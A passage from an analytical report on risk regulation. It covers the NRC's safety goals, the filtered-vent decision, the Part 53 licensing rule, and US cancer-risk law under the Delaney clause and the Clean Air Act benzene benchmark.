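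In March 2013 the commissioners approved the stronger vents but voted four to one against ordering filters. According to Beyond Nuclear, only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the order. Three others wanted to address filtering through a rulemaking, which takes longer and includes public comment, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order. The NRC announced that the rulemaking would produce requirements for cooling the molten core and retaining radioactive material during venting.

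The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked Svinicki's reasoning in *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question (with Only One Sane Answer)*. It said she thought the chain of failures needed before a filter would help was too long ever to occur at an American reactor. It replied that a vent is needed only after the same chain of failures, and that all five commissioners had voted for the vents. This is a good answer to the claim that the accident is too unlikely to matter, but it does not show that filters are worth their cost, because a vent can save the containment and a filter only reduces what escapes through the vent.

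In June 2015 the staff sent the commissioners a draft basis for the rule, with *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015). By then the staff had calculated that the cancer risk near these reactors was well below the objective of 2 in a million a year, even without filters, so it was hard to argue that a further requirement would be a substantial gain. In August the commissioners voted three to one not to seek public comment on the question, with Jeff Baran dissenting. The office of Senator Markey of Massachusetts (2015) called the vote another of the NRC's safety failures since Fukushima.

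A majority of the commissioners could have ordered the filters without breaking any rule about the goals. The commissioners had said in 1993 that "substantial" was flexible enough to allow qualitative arguments, and the staff had made such arguments in 2012. But because the figures showed a risk already below the goal, those who wanted filters had to explain why it needed further reduction. A British inspector could instead have started from the filters on European reactors as established good practice.

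### What the policy form gained and what it left out

Because the goals were policy, the NRC could use them before the calculations were reliable. It could try them for two years, change the radius for cancer from 50 miles to ten after the staff and the advisory committee recommended it, and develop the stand-in figures over the following decade. The goals also caused little litigation. Both lawsuits by the Union of Concerned Scientists concerned the backfit rule. In the first, the group also objected that the rule encouraged too much reliance on risk calculations, but the court annulled the rule on other grounds without addressing that objection. American judges therefore did not have to examine the inputs to a risk calculation in these cases, whereas Dutch judges had to examine the deliveries to Albemarle's plant.

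Reactor designers also went beyond the goals without being ordered to. For new light-water reactors, the industry adopted a target of a one in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The commissioners welcomed the target in 1990 but refused to base new requirements on it. The NRC's goals don't explain the whole improvement, because a melted core also ruins the owner's investment, and the industry described its target as a way to protect that investment.

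Avoiding lawsuits left people who live near reactors in a weaker legal position. Someone who believes a plant exceeds the health objectives cannot point to a breach of the law, because the only enforceable standard is adequate protection, which has no number, and compliance with the regulations is normally taken as proof of it. A plant owner who faces a new requirement is in a stronger position because the backfit rule is a regulation that the NRC has to satisfy. The goals therefore restrain the regulator more than the operator, although neither the Act nor the Policy Statement mentions this difference.

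The other main objection is that both health objectives count deaths but not contaminated land. An accident could force people from their homes for decades and still cause few deaths, particularly if they evacuated in time. Filters are most valuable in this kind of accident. The NRC does count property damage when it compares costs with benefits, but a proposal usually has to pass a screen based on the safety goals first.

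In 1997 the staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that land contamination can be a major harm to society. In 2000 they decided against a numerical goal for it because the methods for predicting contamination far from a plant were weak, and proposed a qualitative statement instead. The commissioners did not adopt it. After Fukushima the staff again offered to explore a policy on property damage, modelled on the safety goals, and the advisory committee supported the idea, with three members disagreeing. On 20 March 2013, the day after they approved the stronger vents without filters, the commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection.

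That decision was reasonable in one respect, since putting property damage in the same tier as adequate protection would have required the NRC to prevent it regardless of cost. But a non-binding goal for land contamination would not have created that requirement, and uncertainty is a weak reason to reject one when the NRC had adopted the health objectives as policy despite large uncertainties.

### Who could change the goals, and who tried

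The commissioners can change the goals by a vote, without amending a regulation or asking Congress. They have not done so since 1986. In 2000 the staff proposed adding the stand-in figures and several clarifications to the Policy Statement. The commissioners at first agreed to include the stand-ins, but in 2001 they declined to issue the revised text and asked for a more thorough revision once the agency had more experience with risk-based regulation. The NRC later considered writing the health objectives into its licensing rules for new reactors but decided against it.

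The NRC did abandon one figure. The Policy Statement had proposed that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it did not define a large release. The staff spent several years looking for a definition. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop. The figure that replaced it in practice, once in 100,000 years of reactor operation for a large *early* release, is nominally ten times looser but covers a narrower kind of event. Dropping the criterion was a form of erosion, but the NRC did so because of a technical conflict between two of its own figures, and it left the health objectives unchanged.

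Only one of the two lawsuits succeeded, and it required the NRC to stop considering cost in decisions about adequate protection. The court did not rule on whether 0.1% was the right level or whether any plant met it, so the resulting legal protection for the public includes no numeric limit.

The decision on filters is the clearest example of one that might have come out differently without the goals, along with the changes that the NRC approved under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The goals probably also stopped some proposals before they reached the commissioners, since staff who expect a requirement to fail the screen have little reason to write it up. Any effect on licences is harder to find, because the commissioners had instructed the staff not to use the goals for specific licensing decisions. A plant therefore could not lose its licence simply for missing them.

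## The decision not to write the safety goals into reactor licensing rules

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The agency had built its existing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, around light-water reactors, so a gas-cooled or molten-fuel design would have needed many exemptions. The new rules became Part 53. In a draft sent to the commissioners on 1 March 2023, the staff proposed to make the quantitative health objectives a requirement for a licence, which would have turned a guidance value into a limit value. The commissioners refused a year later, and under the final rule each applicant proposes its own measure of risk.

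### The gap the staff wanted to fill

The older rules provide adequate protection by prescribing a long list of features, such as emergency cooling and reactor protection systems, so a licence does not depend on the plant's total risk. Framework A, the main part of the draft, prescribed much less. Developers would choose their own safety features and use risk calculations to show that these were good enough.

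The NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*, which accompanied the draft, explains why this required a fixed standard for total risk. Without one, Framework A would have "no equivalent to the collective effects of the prescriptive requirements" in the older rules, and the NRC would lack a basis for finding that a plant provides adequate protection. Section 53.220 of the draft therefore required a plant to meet the health objectives, which work out to annual risks of 5 in ten million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. It covered everything from common faults to very unlikely accidents, except the "design-basis accidents" that a plant must withstand with its highest class of safety equipment, which had separate criteria.

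The staff considered three alternatives:

- They could use only stand-in figures such as core-damage frequency, but "core damage" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already molten.
- They could develop new safety goals, but this would delay the rule considerably.
- They could put the objectives in guidance, but would then have to write other requirements to fill the gap.

They also had to address the commissioners' 1990 instruction not to use the goals for specific licensing decisions. They replied that risk calculations had improved since then, and that the NRC had come to compare plants with the objectives in individual decisions, including the post-Fukushima decision on filters. They proposed using the objectives as one of several criteria, not as the definition of adequate protection.

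The proposal had little support outside the staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in November 2022 that the objectives had limitations and could inhibit innovative approaches. One of its members, Dr. Petti, was more favourable at a meeting with the commissioners in June 2023. He said the objectives would not require more safety than before and advanced reactors would meet them with ample margin. He added that without them "there's a hole", which the staff might fill with additional requirements that would be hard to apply to every technology.

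### Whether anyone could measure compliance

The best-known objection came from the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, opposed using the objectives in a performance-based rule. Such a rule sets a result and lets the operator decide how to achieve it, so the regulator must be able to tell whether the operator has done so. The institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* argued that the health effects in question are too small to measure in real time, so nobody could comply with the requirement.

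A rough calculation bears this out:

1. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 200 of them die of cancer each year from other causes.
2. A plant exactly at the objective adds 2 in a million to each person's yearly risk, or 0.2 deaths a year.
3. Over 40 years that makes 8 extra deaths on top of 8,000. Chance alone typically moves a total of 8,000 by about 90 in either direction.

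Even a plant with ten times the permitted risk would add only 80 deaths, which nobody could distinguish from chance. In practice the effect would be even harder to detect, because most of this risk comes from accidents that will probably never happen. Forty years without an accident would be little evidence that the plant had met the objective.

This is a good argument against enforcing the objectives by observation, but a weaker one against enforcing them by calculation, which is how Dutch authorities apply their limit of one in a million before they grant a permit. The commissioners could have kept the number and added that it applied only to the calculation in a licence application. They added that clarification but also removed the number.

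### The commissioners' votes

The four commissioners then in office (a fifth seat was vacant) voted between July and December 2023, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024). None of them wanted the objectives to be the rule's only measure of risk, although their reasons differed.

Caputo, in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, deleted the paragraph. She cited the 1990 instruction and a 1995 policy statement in which the Commission affirmed that the goals "are intended to be applied generically and are not for plant-specific applications". She also objected that a fixed risk limit left no room for cost, which the NRC must consider in every regulatory action not necessary for adequate protection.

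Her point about cost depends on which of the D.C. Circuit's two tiers the objectives belonged in. This was not obvious, because the staff wanted them to support the finding of adequate protection without defining it. Even if the objectives went beyond adequate protection, the NRC could have weighed the cost once, when it wrote the limit, and then applied the limit uniformly. When a member of the public later complained about cost, the NRC gave a similar answer, pointing to its cost-benefit analysis of the whole rule.

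The 1990 policy is a weaker argument than it looks, because the commissioners were being asked whether to change it. It is a reason for caution, but the staff had explained what had changed since 1990, and Caputo did not address that explanation in the summary.

*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0021* came closest to agreeing with the staff. Crowell thought a rule with few prescribed features needed a standard for total risk, and said he would be concerned about any reactor that could not meet the existing goals. But he agreed with the chair, Chris Hanson, that applicants should define the measure themselves and that it was not a "speed limit" to enforce moment by moment.

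Crowell also saw two drawbacks in letting applicants choose their own measure. The first was for the public. People can comment on a number in a proposed rule, and the NRC has to consider their comments. But an applicant would probably submit its measure in a technical report, and the public's first official chance to respond might be a formal hearing on the licence. The second drawback was for the industry. NRC procedure restricts challenges to regulations in licensing hearings, but not challenges to guidance, so an applicant without a codified number might have to defend its measure in one hearing after another.

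He proposed publishing each measure for comment and, as the agency gained experience, building a library of approved measures in the regulations. He also mentioned that the rule could include the health objectives as an option for applicants.

### The order of March 2024

The commissioners issued their decision on 4 March 2024 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024). They "disapproved codification of the quantitative health objectives" and told the staff to require the following instead:

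- The applicant proposes a "comprehensive plant risk metric", or a set of them, and describes the method for showing that the design meets it.
- The metric approximates the total risk from the plant, covering all its operating modes and all hazards, as far as practicable.
- The NRC's approval of a metric does not by itself indicate adequate protection.
- The operator does not have to show continuously that the plant meets the metric. The NRC uses it for the first licensing decision, and for later ones such as licence amendments.

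The staff also had to look for ways to stop operators from changing an approved metric without permission, such as writing it into the licence. The commissioners asked whether the agency should eventually write such metrics into its rules, so they left open the possibility of a binding number.

The order had support from both parties. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, welcomed it for "addressing major shortcomings", and Senator Tom Carper, a Democrat, thanked the NRC for significant improvements, Utility Dive reported. The Breakthrough Institute called the change appropriate but acknowledged that it made the rule less predictable. It noted that the NRC's existing stand-in figures had taken many years to develop.

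### What section 53.220 requires

The NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024 and received 152 submissions. The commissioners approved the final rule on 26 March 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register four days later (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). It took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain available (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Even if the commissioners had adopted the objectives as a limit, a developer could have avoided it by applying under the older rules.

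Section 53.220 has two main requirements for events other than design-basis accidents. The applicant must provide design features, operating controls and several layers of protection against them. It must also propose a comprehensive risk metric and a "risk performance objective", the value the plant has to meet on that metric. The applicant chooses both the metric and the value, subject to the NRC's approval.

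In its response to comments, the NRC (2026) answered objections from both sides. One commenter wanted the health objectives in the rule because human health should come before efficiency. Another, Tom Gurdziel, asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. The NRC replied that the objectives were one acceptable approach, but that applicants could propose others. It gave much the same reply to Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, who complained that the section was a "back-door" attempt to restore the objectives. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted to move the whole metric into guidance. The NRC refused because that would remove a "foundational element" of the framework.

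The rule's explanatory text therefore still names the health objectives as an acceptable answer. One commenter predicted that applicants would default to them, because it was unrealistic to develop a new metric and get it approved during a single licence application. The NRC denied that the objectives would become a requirement in practice. The commenter's prediction is plausible, since HSE's broadly acceptable level and the Dutch policy figures before 2004 gained influence in much the same way. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide to metrics its staff would accept, and the guide may give applicants more choices.

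Other parts of the rule also became less numerical. The proposal had required a new NRC review if a change to a plant reduced certain safety margins by 25%. A commenter, Romney Duffey, warned that a firm threshold could discourage designers from building in larger margins. The NRC agreed that a specific figure might cause problems and was better left to guidance. It also changed the rule to allow systematic methods of evaluating risk other than probabilistic risk assessment, so some applications may not contain a probability of death to compare with the objectives.

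### An "appropriate level of safety"

The applicant's metric has to provide an "appropriate level of safety", and critics objected that the NRC had not defined that level. One commenter listed six similar terms in the proposal, including "acceptable risk", "safe enough" and "adequate protection", and argued that the NRC used them interchangeably. Without a defined level, the commenter wrote, the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards, which would make the rule arbitrary. The commenter wanted metrics to match the risk level Congress set for air pollutants in the Clean Air Act. The NRC did not accept that this act affected its authority over reactor safety.

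The agency replied that it had used different terms on purpose. "Adequate protection" is the minimum the Atomic Energy Act requires of the whole plant. "Appropriate level of safety" is the standard for the proposed metric, which is one part of the adequate protection finding. The reply did not specify what level is appropriate. The NRC also said the rule was clear enough to ensure safety comparable to that of existing plants, but did not require applicants to meet even the qualitative safety goals.

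The size of the problem depends on the metric. One commenter suggested dropping the health objectives for any plant that could show a dose below 1 rem (10 mSv) at its boundary after an accident. At the 5% per sievert used for the British limits, that dose adds a cancer risk of 5 in 10,000. Such an accident would have to happen more often than once every 250 years to exceed the objective of 2 in a million per year. The proposed metric is therefore at least as strict as the objective for any reactor with less frequent accidents.

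A metric based on a higher dose would be less reassuring. The Nuclear Energy Institute noted that several developers of very small reactors expected no credible accident to expose anyone off the site to more than 100 rem, which a 2007 NRC report had used as the lower threshold for early death. A reactor that met this condition would satisfy the objective for early death. But if an accident exposed everybody within ten miles to 100 rem, the same arithmetic would allow it only once in 25,000 years under the cancer objective. Real doses would fall with distance, but the example still shows that two reasonable metrics can differ greatly in strictness, and the rule does not specify which is strict enough.

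### What a challenger could enforce

No opponent of a new reactor can point to a number in section 53.220 and show that the plant exceeds it. The opponent's position differs from what it would have been under the staff's draft in several ways:

| | Health objectives in the rule | Metric proposed by the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the number | The commissioners, after public comment | The applicant, with the NRC's approval |
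| Can an opponent argue in a licensing hearing that the number is too lax? | Normally not | Yes |
| Can an opponent argue that the plant fails to meet it? | Yes | Yes, as long as the metric has a figure that someone can check |
| Does an operating plant break the rule if its calculated risk later rises above the number? | Disputed: critics read the draft as a continuous duty | No |

Under the draft rule, a community near a proposed reactor could have held the applicant to a level of 2 in a million but could not have disputed that level. Under the final rule, it can dispute the level the applicant proposes but has no fixed figure to enforce. In practice, disputing a proposed level is harder than enforcing a fixed one, because the community has to persuade the hearing board that an approved metric is unsafe, perhaps without the money to commission its own analysis.

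The applicant's number does bind the applicant, but only at licensing. If a design fails the metric its developer proposed, the developer has not met section 53.220 and should not get a licence under Part 53. This should rarely happen, because a sensible developer will choose a metric that its design meets comfortably.

### Dose limits and the duty to go below them

The commissioners also removed an open-ended duty from the staff's draft. American operators already have a duty, similar to the British ALARP duty, to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This means staying well below the yearly limits of 1 mSv for the public and 50 mSv for workers. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, introduced the duty in 1970. In 1975 the NRC added figures for the radioactive releases of light-water reactors, and treated meeting them as conclusive proof that an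 operator had met the duty for releases. This was in effect the "safe harbour" that Fingleton considered for Britain.

The staff wanted Part 53 to require designers as well as operators to apply ALARA, since a small design change can prevent doses that would be expensive to avoid later. The commissioners rejected the design requirement in March 2024. They kept design objectives for releases, and operators would still be subject to the dose limits and ALARA duty in Part 20, the NRC's general radiation rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) suggested that the NRC's answers on this point could signal its broader approach to ALARA.

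In 2026 the NRC proposed revisions to Part 20 itself in response to Executive Order 14300. It said the revisions reflect its reconsideration of ALARA and of the linear no-threshold model, which it described as the basis of ALARA. Under that model every dose adds some risk, however small, so it always makes sense to ask whether a further reduction is worth its cost. If doses below some level do no harm, reducing them further has no benefit to justify the cost.

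A numeric limit is harder to reconsider in this way. The NRC can weaken or delete the duty by rejecting the model behind it, but to loosen a limit it has to propose and defend another number. Limits also tend to stay in place despite evidence that they are too loose. Hirsch (2025), a critic of the NRC's radiation rules, points out that when the agency completed its current limits in 1991, it knew that a new scientific review had substantially raised the estimated risk per unit of dose, and it declined to tighten them. He estimates that exposure at the current worker limit adds a one in five risk of getting cancer. At 5% per sievert, a worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would have a one in ten chance of dying of cancer as a result, and many cancers are not fatal, so his figure is plausible.

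If the NRC deleted ALARA and left the dose limits as they are, its own rules would let a plant expose its neighbours to up to 1 mSv a year, though a separate Environmental Protection Agency rule would still hold power plants to 0.25 mSv. Workers' doses could legally rise to the limit that Hirsch criticises. The NRC adopted that limit together with a duty to keep doses below it, so the limit alone is a poor guide to how much radiation the agency thought a worker should receive.

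## US cancer-risk law: an absolute ban and a presumptive benchmark

US law limits cancer risk in two very different ways. The Delaney clause bans an additive in food, drugs or cosmetics once the regulator finds that it causes cancer, however small the risk to consumers. Under the Clean Air Act's benchmark for toxic pollutants from factories, the highest acceptable cancer risk for the most exposed person is presumptively one in 10,000, and the aim is one in a million. One commenter on the NRC's new reactor rule wanted it to match the cancer risk that Congress had set for air pollutants.

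Both figures are lifetime risks of getting cancer, whereas the Dutch and British figures are yearly risks of death. Spread over 70 years, a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million a year, close to the Dutch limit for homes near hazardous sites. A lifetime risk of one in a million is about one in 70 million a year.

### A ban without a number

In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide that causes cancer, in food. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, said the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Congress put his clause into the law on food additives in 1958 and a similar one into the law on colour additives in 1960. A third covers drugs for food animals.

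Under the Delaney Clause, an additive that induces cancer in people or animals counts as unsafe, and FDA may not approve it. The clause gives no number, but it amounts to a limit of zero. FDA's scientists judge whether the tests were suitable and whether they show that the additive causes cancer. If the scientists find that it does, the dose, the number of consumers and the product's benefits do not affect the decision. For every other kind of harm, the same law requires FDA to consider exposure, cumulative effects and safety factors.

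Congress had a scientific reason for the absolute ban. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told a House committee that nobody could establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Some scientists wanted the secretary to be able to approve minute amounts that experts considered harmless, but the committee refused. Flemming promised that if scientists ever found a basis for safe doses, the government would ask Congress for authority to set them.

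The clause affected more products as testing improved. According to the cosmetics industry, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, and by 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. FDA began to look for reasons why the clause did not apply. It approved the dye Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The Sixth Circuit upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). Former FDA chief counsel Cooper described in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how the agency grew more familiar with quantified risk analysis in these years and more confident in basing decisions on it.

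### Two dyes with almost no risk

In August 1986 FDA approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for cosmetics applied to the skin, although both dyes had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had calculated that the lifetime cancer risk to users was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. At those rates, if all eight billion people alive today used the orange dye throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would be less than one. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had used the red one, the expected number would have been about 27.

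The FDA admitted that the clause, read literally, would forbid both dyes. It claimed "inherent authority" to disregard trivial risks and proposed a general cut-off at a lifetime risk of one in a million. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted FDA's figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. American courts normally let agencies ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The judges concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been, because the statute's wording left no room for an exception, the neighbouring rules for other harms were flexible, and the House committee had considered and rejected a very similar exception in 1960.

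The judges also thought Congress's choice was understandable. Congress was alarmed about cancer, saw little value in colouring lipstick, and could change the law if its scientific premise proved wrong. The judges acknowledged that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but has a one in 10 million risk from other toxic effects.

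After Public Citizen went to court, FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a legal term, so a substance that caused tumours in laboratory animals might not "induce cancer" under the clause if the risk to people was trivial. The court rejected this too, because it would let the agency avoid the ban by redefining the finding that triggers it. The ruling blocked a move similar to one available to Dutch officials, who could make the calculation behind their limit more lenient without changing the limit.

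### Raisins, pesticides and the law of 1996

The Delaney clause caused more trouble for pesticides, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates. EPA could permit residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and those residues could stay in processed food at concentrations up to the level permitted on the raw crop. If processing raised the concentration above that level, the law treated the residue as a food additive, and the clause applied.

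Suppose EPA permits 5 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of grapes, and four kilograms of grapes make one kilogram of raisins. The raisins could then contain 20 milligrams per kilogram. Eating the raisins exposes a person to no more pesticide than eating the grapes they came from, but only the grapes are legal.

In 1988 EPA listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens but continued to permit their residues in processed foods, including raisins and tomato products, because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit set this decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), largely for the reasons the D.C. Circuit had given. EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that the clause might ban some pesticides while permitting others with a higher cancer risk. The court replied that only Congress could change the scheme, and noted that bills to do so were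 pending.

The Supreme Court left the ruling in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides were at risk of a ban. Former EPA administrator William Reilly had warned that more harmful products could replace some of them. EPA's policy widened the effect by requiring the agency to withdraw permission for a pesticide's use on the raw crop whenever the pesticide could not get permission for the processed food. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that EPA had proposed to withdraw the permissions for the processed foods named in the case but had not yet withdrawn those for the raw crops.

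The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 redefined "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues and applied one standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", to raw and processed food alike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the act did not repeal the Delaney clause, despite widespread reports that it had. EPA must now consider a person's total exposure to a pesticide, including from sources other than food.

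The Act contains no figure for this standard, but the House committee wrote in its report that it expected EPA to keep treating a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible. The courts had refused to read that number into a ban, but it became a guidance value with the committee's approval.

The Act also lets EPA keep an existing permission above the safe level if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a significant disruption of the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk may be at most ten times the safe level, and the lifetime risk at most twice the safe level. Farmers, food processors, chemical companies and environmental groups supported the Act, which passed the House and the Senate within two days in July. The lawsuits probably helped, because they had ended the informal exceptions that made the old law workable for industry.

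### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to food colours, and FDA used it to ban Red No. 3, a dye common in sweets and cake icing. In 1969 FDA had permanently approved the dye for food and for drugs taken by mouth. In 1990 it concluded that the dye caused thyroid tumours in male rats and ended its use in cosmetics, but left the approval for food in place.

Advocacy groups petitioned FDA in 2008 and again in 2022, and the agency revoked the approval in January 2025, after California had passed its own ban. Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, mentions widespread criticism of FDA's slowness. Food makers may use the dye until 15 January 2027, and drug makers until 18 January 2028.

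In the Federal Register's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), FDA concluded that the dye met the general safety standard but that it had to revoke the approval anyway "as a matter of law". It explained that the tumours appear to result from a disturbance of thyroid hormones to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Studies in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had found no cancer. The highest human intake was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and 35.8 milligrams had no adverse effect in male rats. FDA called this a 210-fold margin, although the ratio of those two figures is about 143. It refused to consult an advisory committee because it saw no genuine dispute about whether the dye caused cancer in male rats.

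By FDA's account, the ban will therefore prevent few cancers or none. The delay also shows a weakness of the clause, which prohibits approval but did not force FDA to act promptly on a dye it had already approved. In 1987, the judges who refused to allow Orange No. 17 let FDA keep postponing its decision on Red No. 3, whose approval for cosmetics was still provisional. The law on provisional approvals allowed postponement while FDA completed its investigations in good faith.

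### What counts as safe air

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". If no dose of a carcinogen is harmless, a strict reading could require zero emissions and close many factories. EPA avoided that reading but moved slowly, and by 1990 it had listed only eight pollutants as hazardous.

One of the eight was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1976 EPA ordered plants to install the best available controls, which it expected to cut emissions to 5% of their uncontrolled level. It claimed it could avoid imposing costs "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction, the same phrase British courts use for the duty to reduce risk. An environmental group sued, and in 1977 EPA proposed amendments. It withdrew them in 1985, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group,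 sued.

The full bench of the D.C. Circuit ruled in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987) that EPA had wrongly considered cost and technical feasibility in deciding what level was safe. It required two steps:

1. EPA decides what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health.
2. EPA sets the standard at that level or below it, to provide the ample margin. Here it may consider cost and feasibility.

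The same court split nuclear regulation into two similar tiers that year.

The judges also held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. They relied on *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene in workplaces because the workplace regulator had not shown that exposure under the old limit posed a significant risk. The main opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The Court did not set a limit at one in 1,000, but the regulator has since used the figure as a guide, mainly to decide whether a risk is significant enough for it to act.

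### The benzene rule and how it works at one plant

After the vinyl chloride ruling, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to send back its earlier standards for benzene leaks, and the court agreed in December 1987. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) proposed new standards. According to Travis (1988), EPA put forward four possible values for acceptable risk. Travis wanted a method that took account of the size of the exposed population and could also be used under other laws, but EPA's administrator thought that risk levels chosen under the Clean Air Act had little value elsewhere.

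In the final rule, EPA (1989) undertook to protect as many people as possible to a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. It also set a presumptive ceiling of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person. Since then, the two numbers have come in at different stages. Suppose that a chemical plant releases a carcinogen and its most exposed neighbour faces a lifetime risk of 300 in a million:

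1. The risk is three times the ceiling of 100 in a million, so EPA presumes it unacceptable. It requires controls that remove 70% of the emissions, whatever they cost, and the neighbour's risk falls to 90 in a million.
2. EPA then considers the margin of safety. Suppose that a million people live within 50 kilometres and their average risk is now 10 in a million. The plant would cause about ten cancers among them over 70 years.

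EPA could choose among further measures:

| Further measure | Cost a year | Highest individual risk afterwards | Cancers prevented over 70 years | Cost per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and repair leaks more often | $0.5 million | 72 in a million | 2 | $17.5 million |
| Install a new incinerator for waste gas | $5 million | 45 in a million | 5 | $70 million |
| Cut emissions by 99%, probably by closing the plant | The value of the plant's output | About one in a million | 9.9 | Far higher |

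EPA might require the leak repairs and reject the rest, or require the incinerator too if it explained why. If one in a million were a limit value, like the Dutch figure, only the third option would be lawful. At a plant whose highest risk was already 90 in a million, EPA would skip the first step and consider only the margin of safety.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the final benzene rules would cut emissions by 20,000 tons a year within two years. According to BNA Daily Environment Report's *Residual Risk Standards* (2005), the benzene standard for storage tanks left more than 99% of the people living within 50 kilometres with a risk of one in a million or less.

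### Congress adopts the benchmark

In 1990 Congress rewrote the law to speed up regulation. It listed about 190 pollutants itself and told EPA to base the first round of standards on technology. Existing plants had to perform at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% in their industry. EPA then had to check how much risk remained. If the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was not below one in a million, EPA had to "promulgate standards" for that industry within eight years.

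Congress provided that the section did not affect EPA's interpretation of the old law, and cited the Federal Register of 14 September 1989, where the benzene rule had appeared. It did not write the rule's two figures into the Act as limits. The Senate had passed a fixed limit for carcinogens, but the final Act followed the House version, which left EPA more discretion.

The arrangement reached court after EPA reviewed 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. In 2006 it found that nobody near them faced a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million, and that only two plants posed a risk that high. EPA considered a somewhat stricter rule but readopted the existing one. NRDC and a Louisiana group argued that the Act required EPA to bring the risk down to one in a million.

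They lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). The court read the figure as a trigger that requires EPA to hold a rulemaking but does not specify its outcome. It reasoned that Congress could easily have written a "bright line" if it had wanted one, and called the provision a "deliberately ambiguous compromise". The court also held that EPA may consider cost in setting the margin of safety, because the agency had done so in the benzene rule that Congress endorsed.

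The plaintiffs also attacked EPA's data, which came from a questionnaire that the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, sent to its members. Only 44% of the plants had answered, and the emissions figures dated from 1999. The plaintiffs suspected that the dirtiest plants had not answered. The judges accepted EPA's explanation that it had filled gaps with cautious assumptions. They asked whether EPA had acted reasonably, "not whether it has acted flawlessly". The Dutch Council of State was more demanding when it annulled Amsterdam's housing plan for incomplete information, although both courts left the choice of an acceptable risk to others.

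The ruling made one in a million a screening value and an aspiration. The status of one in 10,000 is less clear, because the judges described it as a "maximum", which would make it a limit value, while EPA calls it "presumptively acceptable", which makes it a presumptive benchmark. EPA's reading makes it easier to leave risks just below one in 10,000 alone, as EPA did in 2006. NRDC (2008) responded with a campaign to make EPA reopen scores of its air-pollution rules.

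### Ethylene oxide and the presidential exemptions

In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas that chemical plants produce and sterilising firms use on medical equipment, was about 60 times more potent as a carcinogen than it had estimated. This raised the calculated risk near some plants far above the benchmark of one in 10,000, which had not changed. In 2024 EPA adopted stricter standards for commercial sterilisers and for the synthetic organic chemical industry, whose rule it had left unchanged in 2006.

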